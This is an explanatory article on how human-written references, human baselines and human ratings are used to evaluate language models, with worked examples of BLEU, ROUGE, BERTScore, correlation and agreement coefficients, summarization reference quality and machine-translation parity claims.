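# Human answers as a yardstick for language models, and when they are a weak one

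## Three uses of human answers in testing language models

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Researchers test such programs mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule is simple when a question has one short correct answer. But a translation, a summary or an explanation can be good in many different ways, so the people who build benchmarks ask other people to write a good answer, take the test alongside the model, or grade what the model wrote. For a long time, people did all of these things better than any program. They now score below the models on many benchmarks, though still above them on others. The meaning of a low human score depends on which of these jobs the people had.

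Suppose two people and a language model each explain why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. Ana, a baker, writes that the starch in the crumb slowly crystallises again after baking, which makes the bread firm, and that cold speeds this up. Ben writes that the air in the refrigerator dries the bread out, a common belief that is mostly wrong, since bread firms up in a sealed bag too. The model gives much the same explanation as Ana, at twice the length, and adds that freezing nearly stops the process.

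The makers of the test can store Ana's answer and score every other answer by its similarity to hers. Her text is then a *reference*, and the scoring procedure is a reference-based metric. Well-known examples are BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that two texts share. (A reference-free metric scores an answer without comparing it to a human one.) Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, state the underlying assumption that the more similar a text is to the human one, the better it is. With Ana's answer as the reference, Ben scores below the model, which is the right result. If the makers had stored Ben's answer instead, Ana and the model would both lose marks even though their answers are right. Ana's own score is never meaningful because her answer matches itself perfectly, so the "human score" on such a test always belongs to someone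 other than the person who wrote the reference.

People can also take the test themselves for comparison with the model. Ana and Ben answer under the same rules as the model, an examiner or a metric scores all the answers, and the people's result is the *human baseline*. This result depends heavily on who took the test and how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both Ana and Ben belong in that sample, but testing whether a model can replace a food scientist requires a different one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, therefore calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. Reports often omit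 such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit.

Finally, people can grade answers they didn't write. Two raters, Carla and Dev, score each answer for quality. A cheaper procedure is then tested on how well it reproduces their ratings, which is called *meta-evaluation*. The procedure can be a metric or a *model judge*, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. How well the raters could have answered the question themselves doesn't matter for this use.

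### Two things called correlation

Researchers often describe a measure as "correlation-based" or speak of "correlation with human judgment". This can mean either how closely a metric's scores follow people's ratings or how closely one rater's scores follow those of the other raters, which is called *human-human agreement*.

A person can write poor answers and still be good at rating other people's. A metric that follows human ratings closely will give Ben's answer a low score, so he is a weak writer by a well-tested measure. But when he rates other people's answers on a subject he knows, he may put them in almost the same order as the other raters do. Ana may write the best answers in the group but grade erratically. If a report puts humans at 0.6 on a correlation-based measure, the reader still has to find out whether a metric gave human writing a score of 0.6 or one rater's scores correlated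 at 0.6 with the other raters' scores.

### Computing agreement by hand

Suppose two more people answer the bread question, and Carla and Dev rate all five answers from 1 to 10. Both raters average 7.

| Answer by | Carla | Dev | Carla minus 7 | Dev minus 7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 6 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Third person | 6 | 5 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Fourth person | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
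| Ana | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

*Pearson's correlation* measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The products in the last column add up to 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 for each rater, so r = 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line.

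*Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's applied to ranks. When no two scores are equal it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between the two ranks of the same answer. Four of the five answers differ by one rank, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 again.

*Kendall's correlation* counts pairs. Five answers make ten pairs. Carla and Dev order eight of them the same way (C, concordant) and two in opposite ways (D, discordant), namely Ben against the third person and Ana against the model. The usual version, tau-b, is

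$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

where the T terms count pairs that only one of the raters scored equal. There are none here, so τ = 6/10 = 0.6. The ratings are the same ones that gave 0.8 a moment ago, which is why a Kendall value from one paper cannot sit next to a Pearson value from another.

The coefficients also fail in different ways. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses invented scores to show that one extreme point can lift Pearson's correlation for a noisy metric to 0.99, while Kendall's is 0.82. Kendall's, however, handles ties poorly. In another example from the paper, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets only one of the fifteen pairs wrong. A second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and misses all six ties. Kendall's tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, even though the first metric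 gets 93% of the pairs right, counting ties, and the second only 60%. The problem grows as systems improve, because raters find no fault in many of the outputs and give them the same top score.

None of the three coefficients measures how strict a rater is. If Dev takes two points off every answer, his scores become 4, 3, 5, 7 and 6. His average drops to 5, but his deviations from it stay the same, and so do all three correlations. With a pass mark of 6, however, Carla passes four answers and Dev passes two. Real raters differ in this way too. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 168 images, and their average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

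*Krippendorff's alpha* does register it. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where the observed disagreement, D_o, compares scores that different raters gave to the same answer, and the expected disagreement, D_e, is what would arise if chance had dealt out the scores. For numerical ratings disagreement means squared difference. With two raters who both score every answer, D_o is the average squared difference between their scores for the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference over all possible pairs of the pooled scores, 45 pairs in the case of ten scores.

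With Dev's original scores, D_o is 4/5 = 0.8 and D_e is 200/45, about 4.44, so alpha is 0.82. With the stricter scores, D_o rises to 24/5 = 4.8 and D_e to 300/45, about 6.67, so alpha falls to 0.28. Pearson's correlation is 0.8 in both cases. The lower alpha is acceptable to someone who only wants to pick the best answer, but not to someone who needs the scores themselves to be meaningful.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficient works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For unordered labels, it scores disagreement as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. According to *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), alpha assumes that the raters follow the same instructions, that they are interchangeable, and that nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A person and a model judge are hardly interchangeable.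 Agreement coefficients also allow for random slips, which change when the rating is repeated, while a program's errors tend to recur. It is therefore safer to report agreement among people and agreement between people and a machine separately.

### Single answers and whole systems

A benchmark usually compares several systems over many questions, and a metric can follow human ratings of the systems while misjudging their individual answers. Write x_ij for the metric's score of system i's answer to question j, z_ij for the human rating of that answer, and c for any of the correlation coefficients. *System-level correlation* averages over the questions before it correlates:

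$$r_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_N),\,(\bar{z}_1,\dots,\bar{z}_N)\big)$$

*Item-level correlation* works on the scores of single answers. One common form correlates the N systems' scores within each question and then averages over the M questions:

$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{1j},\dots,x_{Nj}),\,(z_{1j},\dots,z_{Nj})\big)$$

Other forms correlate the scores within each system across the questions, or pool all the answers into one list. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, suppose three systems each answer two questions. People rate the first system's answers 9 and 7, the second's 6 and 4, and the third's 3 and 1. A metric scores the same answers 7 and 9, 4 and 6, and 1 and 3. Each system's average is the same under both, so the system-level Pearson correlation is 1. The correlation within each question is also 1, but in the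 pooled list it is 0.71. Within each system it is −1, because the metric scores the answer people rated lower above the one they rated higher.

Papers use different names for these levels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses "sample-level" for the version within each question. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) call that version "input level" and reserve "item level" for the version within each system. Deutsch and colleagues call the version within each question "group-by-item", a label that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still uses.

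System-level correlations are often higher, since errors on single answers partly cancel in an average. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, which for translation into English correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of systems but below 0.5 with ratings of single segments. System-level correlations are also calculated from few data points. Gao and colleagues note that a typical dataset has from a few to a few dozen systems, compared with tens to thousands of inputs. A metric with a high system-level correlation may correctly rank the model's average above Ben's and still be a poor guide to which of them explained the bread.

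### Reliability and validity

Agreement among raters is evidence of *reliability*, the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if other people rated the same answers. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, connects this to alpha through a simple model in which every rating is an overall average, plus an effect of the particular answer, plus noise. Under that model

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

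so an alpha of 0.82 would mean that 82% of the variance comes from real differences between the answers and 18% from noise.

*Validity* is whether the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and agreement cannot establish that. Carla, Dev and a hundred others might all prefer longer answers. Their ratings would agree well and would still favour the model's answer over Ana's for its length. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise but not a bias that the raters share. A test that uses Ben's answer as its reference is an extreme case, because an overlap program returns the same score on every run but consistently favours the wrong explanation.

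### Why people set the upper limit

None of this mattered much when early systems wrote plainly worse than people. The gap was wide enough that likeness to the human reference, though a rough measure, was a fair stand-in for quality, and a program that moved closer to the professional's version was almost certainly improving. Oliva and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, describe metrics as better at spotting poor systems than at separating middling from good ones.

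Researchers have also used agreement among people to estimate the best score a model could get on labels and ratings. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study of marking noun phrases in sentences, scored seven annotators as if they were a competing system and treated their agreement with the official labels as an upper bound for any program trained on their work. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* took agreement between annotators as roughly the best a classifier could do. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimated the ceiling for a model judge from the average correlation between one person's ratings and everyone's combined ratings, but warned that models may exceed it.

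Once models exceed such ceilings, a human score can no longer be interpreted on its own. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on a test and people score 0.5. The model may have explained stale bread better than they did. But the test's makers may instead have stored an answer like Ben's, or chosen a metric that rewards length. If the scores are correlations with other people's ratings, noise in those ratings may also be limiting how high any one person can score.

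## Scoring by similarity to a human reference

Suppose a test uses an editor's news sentence, "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday", as its reference. A model writes "The council rejected the plan on Monday", and a second person writes "Councillors voted the proposal down this week". The person's sentence is correct, though less specific about the day, while the model's is wrong. But six of the model's seven words appear in the reference, and only one of the person's does ("the"), so a metric that counts shared words scores the wrong answer much higher.

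### Counting shared words

*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) proposed the metric of that name as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translations. For each length n from one to four, a program counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (sequences of n words) also occur in a reference, then divides by the candidate's total number of n-grams. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so repeating it beyond that doesn't raise the score. A candidate consisting of "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 7/7.

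If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The factor b lowers the score of texts that are too short. Without it, a program could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

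The model's sentence about the council gets 6/7 for single words, 5/6 for pairs, 4/5 for triples and 3/4 for sequences of four. The product is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81. Both texts have seven words, so b is 1. The person's sentence gets 1/7 for single words and nothing for pairs, which makes its BLEU score zero. Single sentences often score zero for this reason, so Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over the whole test before they divide.

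ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and compares its length with the length of each text. Both sentences in the example are as long as the reference, so their ROUGE-L scores are 6/7 and 1/7, or 0.86 and 0.14. Despite ROUGE's age, 79% of the summarization papers at three conferences in 2023 and 2024 used it, according to *References Matter* (2025).

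Papineni and colleagues knew that a good translation can lose points by chance. If a candidate has "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia", the longer n-grams don't match, even though both phrasings are correct. They expected such losses to cancel out, as long as the references came from translators with different styles and every system was scored in the same way. In their own test, the scores ranked three commercial programs and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. Against two references, the programs got between 0.05 and 0.09, a translator who was a native speaker of neither language got 0.19, and a native English speaker got 0.26.

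A good answer can score low because its wording happens to differ from the reference. This cancels out only if it is equally likely to happen to all the models and people being compared. A model trained on thousands of texts by the people who wrote the references will match their wording more often than a person who has never seen those texts, however well that person writes.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

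BERTScore replaces the words with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Let u₁ to u_m be the embeddings of the reference and v₁ to v_n those of the candidate. Each word is paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

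$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

"Proposal" now nearly counts as a match for "plan", and "councillors" for "council", so the second person's score goes up. But "Monday" is also close to "Tuesday", because the two words occur in the same kinds of sentence, so getting the day wrong lowers the model's score only slightly. Oliva and colleagues describe the same weakness with negation, where sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

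Researchers build learned metrics, such as BLEURT, by training a language model to predict how people rated a candidate text, given the candidate and its reference. A learned metric could learn to score a wrong day lower than a paraphrase if the training ratings include enough mistakes of that kind. It tends to be less reliable on subjects and languages that the ratings didn't cover.

None of this helps when the reference itself is wrong, like Ben's explanation of stale bread.

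### Scoring a person against other people

When several people have answered the same question, researchers can hold out one answer, score it against the rest, and repeat this for each person in turn. With M human answers r₁ to r_M, which together form the set R, and a metric s, this leave-one-out score is

$$H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s\big(r_i,\; R \setminus \{r_i\}\big)$$

The comparison is only fair if the models are also scored against M − 1 references, because extra references raise the score. The native English speaker in the BLEU study scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. Standard ROUGE software therefore scores the models against each set of M − 1 references too, and averages the results. In *Show and Tell*, a paper on describing images in words, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) scored people against four captions and their system against five, then added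 the average benefit of a fifth reference to the human score. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem by collecting one more human caption for each test image and scoring it like a model's caption.

A human answer scored by its similarity to another person's answer falls far below the maximum, even when nobody has made a mistake. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) quote two captions that people wrote for the same image. One mentions a shiny metal pot with diced veggies in it, and the other a pan of chopped vegetables on the stove. They count no words in common between the two captions.

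Using more references helps. If a second editor adds the reference "On Tuesday councillors voted the proposal down", five consecutive words of the second person's seven-word sentence now match, and its BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.61. The model's wrong answer stays at 0.81, so it still scores higher, but by much less.

Chen and colleagues use a small probability model for this. Let p be the probability that a person mentions some object or property, with a particular word, when it is there in the image. If people choose their words independently, and one more person uses that word, the chance that none of the k references contains it is

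$$(1-p)^k$$

Almost everyone who sees an elephant writes "elephant", so a caption that correctly uses the word will almost always match a reference. Only some people would write "bright". If each reference independently has a 20% chance of containing such a word, a correct use goes unmatched 33% of the time with five references (0.8⁵) and about 0.01% of the time with forty. Measured scores also rose with more references. The extra human caption had a BLEU score, using n-grams of up to four words, of 0.217 against five references and 0.471 on a random subset of 5,000 images with forty references each.

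The formula may also explain why a program can score higher than people. A person who adds an apt detail is much more likely to differ from the reference than a system that sticks to the words nearly everyone uses. Vinyals and colleagues trained their system to maximize the probability of the human captions in its training data, and 80% of the captions that its first version ranked highest were word-for-word copies of training captions.

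### The 2015 captioning challenge

In 2015 the makers of COCO, the image dataset that Chen and colleagues describe, invited research groups to submit captioning systems. Fifteen entries and a set of human captions went through both the automatic metrics and a large human evaluation. One of the metrics, METEOR, also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. Another, CIDEr, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the images and averages the similarity over all the references.

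Vinyals and colleagues report that, with forty references per image, human captions ranked 13th of 16 on BLEU, 11th on ROUGE, 6th on CIDEr and 3rd on METEOR. Anderson and colleagues put them 7th on CIDEr and 4th on METEOR. Human judges ranked the human captions quite differently. The table compares these captions with Google's entry, which shared first place among the systems. The table's four metric scores use five references.

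| Measure | Human captions | Google's entry |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.217 | 0.309 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| CIDEr | 0.854 | 0.943 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.254 |
| Judges found it at least as good as a human caption | 64% | 27% |
| Judges took it for a human caption | 68% | 32% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.84 | 4.11 |
| Amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 2.74 |

Google's system is ahead on every metric, but the judges put people well ahead on every question. Human captions get only 64% on the first question because they are compared with another human caption, which is sometimes better. These early systems made obvious mistakes, so there is little doubt that the judges were right.

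Anderson and colleagues correlated each metric's scores for whole systems with the judges' verdicts. Pearson's correlation with the share of captions judged at least as good as a human one was 0.05 for BLEU, 0.15 for ROUGE-L, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.53 for METEOR. BLEU's correlation with the judged amount of detail was −0.63. This fits the formula above, since other people are least likely to mention details.

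Their own metric, SPICE, breaks each caption into statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them, and counts the statements that match. Its Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.88, and it was the only metric to rank human captions first. But these correlations rest on only sixteen points, and the point for human captions is extreme, which can inflate a Pearson correlation. On single captions from another dataset, SPICE did barely better than CIDEr (Kendall's correlation was 0.45 against 0.44), while human raters agreed with each other at 0.73.

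Word overlap was a very poor way to compare people with systems, but it had some use for comparing systems with each other. Vinyals and colleagues found that changes that raised a metric's score generally improved their captions.

### When the references change

If a score depends on the reference's wording, it should change when a different person writes the reference. *References Matter* measures by how much. One of its datasets, SummEval, has 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each. The researchers scored every human summary against the other ten. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100, and two other datasets had similarly low averages of 27.5 and 24.9. For a typical SummEval article, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summaries were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart, while the outputs of 20 models spanned less than 20 points. Some of the human spread may reflect real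 differences in quality, but a single person's score on a single article means very little.

Metric scores are steadier when averaged over many articles, and researchers mostly use these averages to rank systems. To test the rankings, the study picked one human reference per article at random, ranked the 20 systems, and repeated this 100 times. It then calculated Kendall's correlation between the rankings.

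| Metric | Average correlation between rankings | Pairs of systems that change places |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 31% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 25% |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 12% |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 11% |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 7% |

The last column follows from the definition of Kendall's correlation. Without ties, a correlation of τ means that a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs are in opposite order. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so with BLEU about 59 pairs switch order when the references are other people's summaries. The version of ROUGE that takes the best match needs between five and ten references to become as stable as BERTScore is with one.

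In a similar test in 2002, Papineni and colleagues picked one of four references at random for each news story, and the ranking of their systems did not change. But they compared only a handful of translations, which differed widely in quality. Twenty systems of similar quality are much harder to rank.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval, but with a single reference, its scores for individual summaries followed human ratings less closely than ROUGE's did. Another of the datasets, GUMSum, covers twelve kinds of text, and four recent language models wrote all of its candidate summaries. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings on GUMSum, and extra references didn't improve the correlation.

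### References that are worse than the outputs

Extra references don't help much if they are all poor. Suppose quality is a single number, the reference has a quality of 6, and a metric gives higher scores to outputs closer to 6. The metric correctly ranks an output of quality 5 above one of quality 3, but it also ranks a 7 above a 9 and scores the 9 no higher than the 3. Real texts differ in many ways at once, but distance from the reference still indicates a fault only when the reference is better than the outputs.

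News summarization reached this point around 2022. Researchers had needed very large numbers of articles with summaries, so they built its two main datasets from text that was already on news websites and hadn't been written to serve as reference summaries. The references in CNN/DM are the bullet-point highlights next to articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For XSum, the researchers took more than 226,000 BBC articles, removed the introductory sentence from each, and used it as the summary of the rest.

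XSum uses the introductory sentence of a news article as the reference summary for the rest, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators compare 500 XSum references with their articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word as having no support in the article. Most of the unsupported material was probably true. For example, one reference gives 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, but the article doesn't mention the year. A program that sees only the article must either guess such facts or lose points for leaving them out.

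The models in the study, which had learned from such references, often added material from outside the article, and more than 90% of it was false. The metrics were poor at detecting these errors. One summary misidentified the Conservative candidate Zac Goldsmith as a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" who had already won the election, but still got a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, compared with 66.7 for a correct summary of the same article. Across all the summaries, the Spearman correlation with annotators' judgments of whether the article supported the summary was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore. It was 0.43 for a program that checked whether the article implied the summary, without using the reference.

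### GPT-3 and the news summaries

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 that was given only an instruction with two systems trained on the standard datasets. One of these, BRIO, had the highest scores to date on both CNN/DM and XSum. The other, T0, was trained on many different tasks. Raters read summaries of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles and picked the best and worst summary of each. The articles were all from 2022, so GPT-3 couldn't have seen them in training. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best, or tied for best, on 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. The runners-up got 36% and 30%.

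On the standard test sets, ROUGE-L gave the opposite ranking. BRIO scored 31.4 and GPT-3 scored 24.7 on the CNN articles, while on XSum BRIO scored 41.0 and GPT-3 scored 20.6. GPT-3's scores were lower than those earlier studies had reported for copying the first three sentences of the article.

The results by dataset support the idea that familiarity with the references explains much of this. T0 had trained on three of the study's four standard datasets, and it beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L on those three. GPT-3 was slightly ahead on the fourth, Newsroom.

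The study shows that similarity to the journalists' text was a bad way to rank the systems. It doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote better than the journalists, because the raters never saw the references. Another limitation is that the metric scores and the human ratings come from different articles. And although the majorities were clear, all three raters agreed that GPT-3 was best on less than 30% of the articles.

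Goyal and colleagues also tried several reference-free metrics, but none matched people's rankings of the systems on both datasets. Some of these metrics had been trained on the same references. Others had been tested only on older systems, which made different kinds of mistakes.

### Replacing the references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the references. For 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DM, three raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, without knowing where it came from. Most of the automatic systems did better than the references on all three measures. The XSum references were faithful in only 37% of the ratings, against 97% for Instruct Davinci, the best version of GPT-3. The CNN/DM references did better on faithfulness,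 at 84%, but they are bullet points strung together, which makes a poor paragraph. Their coherence was only 3.20, against 4.15 for Instruct Davinci.

These weaknesses carried over into the metrics. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the systems' ROUGE-L scores and their human ratings, alongside the ratings the references received.

| Dataset and quality | Rating of the references | Correlation of ROUGE-L with human ratings |
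|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, faithfulness | 84% | 0.54 |
| CNN/DM, coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DM, relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 37% | −0.27 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 | 0.71 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-L followed the human ratings best for qualities that the references had. For faithfulness on XSum, the correlation was negative, so systems that invented more tended to score higher. Poor references also made the models' own summaries worse. With five XSum references in the prompt as examples, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%.

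To find out what good references would change, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers based on their summaries of five trial articles. They paid the writers $4 per article to write about 50 words on each of 100 articles, as if for a newsletter. Raters from the same pool as before then scored a random sample of the summaries.

| Summaries by | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
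| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

When scored against the old references, people appeared to do far worse than the model. The gap nearly disappeared when the references were summaries that freelancers had written for the task. With these new references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum also changed from negative to clearly positive, although this was a small first test of one metric and one quality.

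An experiment in the opposite direction gave a matching result. *On navigating with a faulty compass*, a researcher's summary of a 2024 conference paper, describes how the team gradually replaced good references with three random sentences from the document. The more references they replaced, the less closely ROUGE-1 followed the human ratings of the systems. Only the references changed, so they must be the cause. Averaging ROUGE-1 with a reference-free metric made the result much less sensitive to bad references.

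### Telling the two failures apart

A low score for human text can mean either that the metric missed a good answer or that the text really was worse. The most direct check is to have raters compare the human text with the model's output, without showing them the reference or telling them who wrote what. The COCO judges ranked the human captions first, so the overlap metrics were at fault, but the news summary raters ranked the references near the bottom, so better metrics alone would not have been enough.

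Adding independently written references is a useful second check. If good answers were losing points over their wording, their scores should rise a lot, as the human captions' scores did when the number of references went from five to forty. If the references share a fault, adding more of the same kind will change the scores little. Researchers then have to get better references from another source and see whether the metric agrees more closely with human ratings.

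A stored reference can also be scored against other people's answers, without raters. *References Matter* did this with the CNN/DM highlights in SummEval, using ten summaries that paid volunteers from the public had written later. On the word-overlap metrics, the highlights scored below the models' outputs in all cases but one. This fits the poor ratings that Zhang and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the COCO captions, which were good, also scored badly on word overlap with other people's captions. On BLEURT, however, the same highlights scored above almost all of the older systems, though still below the recent language models.

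Human raters sometimes disagree about which text is better, too. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between a freelancer's summary and Instruct Davinci's, the two came out even overall, but the raters hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Each rater had a fairly steady preference for one or the other. The summaries differed largely in style. Instruct Davinci copied about 12 words at a time from the article, while the freelancers copied only about 2. In such a case neither text is a poor reference, and the distance between them mostly reflects how much each writer paraphrases.

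## Human translations ranked against machine translations

Having raters compare human and machine texts without knowing which is which avoids the problems of scoring by similarity. Translation has the longest record of such comparisons because WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly contest. The organisers have translators write reference translations of new texts, collect machine translations of the same texts, and ask raters to judge them all. The references are ranked with the machine translations, so they also serve as a human baseline.

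### How raters score a translation

The most detailed protocol is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). A rater goes through the translation in segments, which are sentences or short paragraphs, marks every error, and records its type and severity. WMT researchers mostly use the penalty points from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*:

$$\text{penalty} = 25\,n_{\text{non-translation}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

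Each n is the number of errors of that kind in the segment, and the last n counts minor punctuation errors. An entry's MQM score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better. Suppose a German article reports that a council rejected a plan on Tuesday. A translation that says "Monday" has a major error and gets 5 penalty points, while one with the right day but a clumsy phrase gets 1.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The rater marks faulty words as minor or major errors, without naming the type of error, then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a newer version in which the rater sees several translations of the same text at once.

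### The first claims of parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no significant difference between raters' scores for the machine and for a person. This definition makes parity easier to reach when measurement is poor, because careless raters and small samples hide real differences.

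The original raters had judged single sentences out of context. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators rate some of the same translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. On accuracy, the translators had no clear preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same committee two different names, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

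Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that professional translators distinguished human from machine output better than non-experts did. The researchers also found faults in the human translations that the system had supposedly matched. Part of the Chinese test text was itself translated from English, and when they left that part out, the evidence no longer supported parity between the system and human translators.

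The 2019 contest led to similar claims, including some of superhuman performance. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral repeated the evaluation for three language pairs with more context and more proficient raters, and rejected every claim except parity for English–German. Freitag and colleagues then had professionals apply MQM to ten of the top entries, including the human references, in each of two language pairs from the 2020 contest. The professionals' ranking was quite different from the contest's, and they clearly preferred the human translations.

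### Rankings from 2022 to 2025

Better rating methods therefore favoured human translations at first, but they no longer do so reliably. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the MQM ratings from the 2022 to 2024 contests and looked up where the human references ranked. The scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the raters, guidelines and texts differ. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two human references.

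| Year and languages | Rank of the reference | Its MQM score | Best system's score | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 40.5% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86.2% |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 58.9% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30.2% |
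| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 86.7% |
| 2024 English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 18.6% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024, but some of the 2024 gaps were small. The Japanese–Chinese reference trailed the best system, Claude 3.5, by 0.13 points per segment, or one minor error in about eight segments. Only one rater scored each segment, so a different rater could easily have reversed that order. The Spanish reference trailed GPT-4 by 0.43 points per segment, or one major error in about twelve segments.

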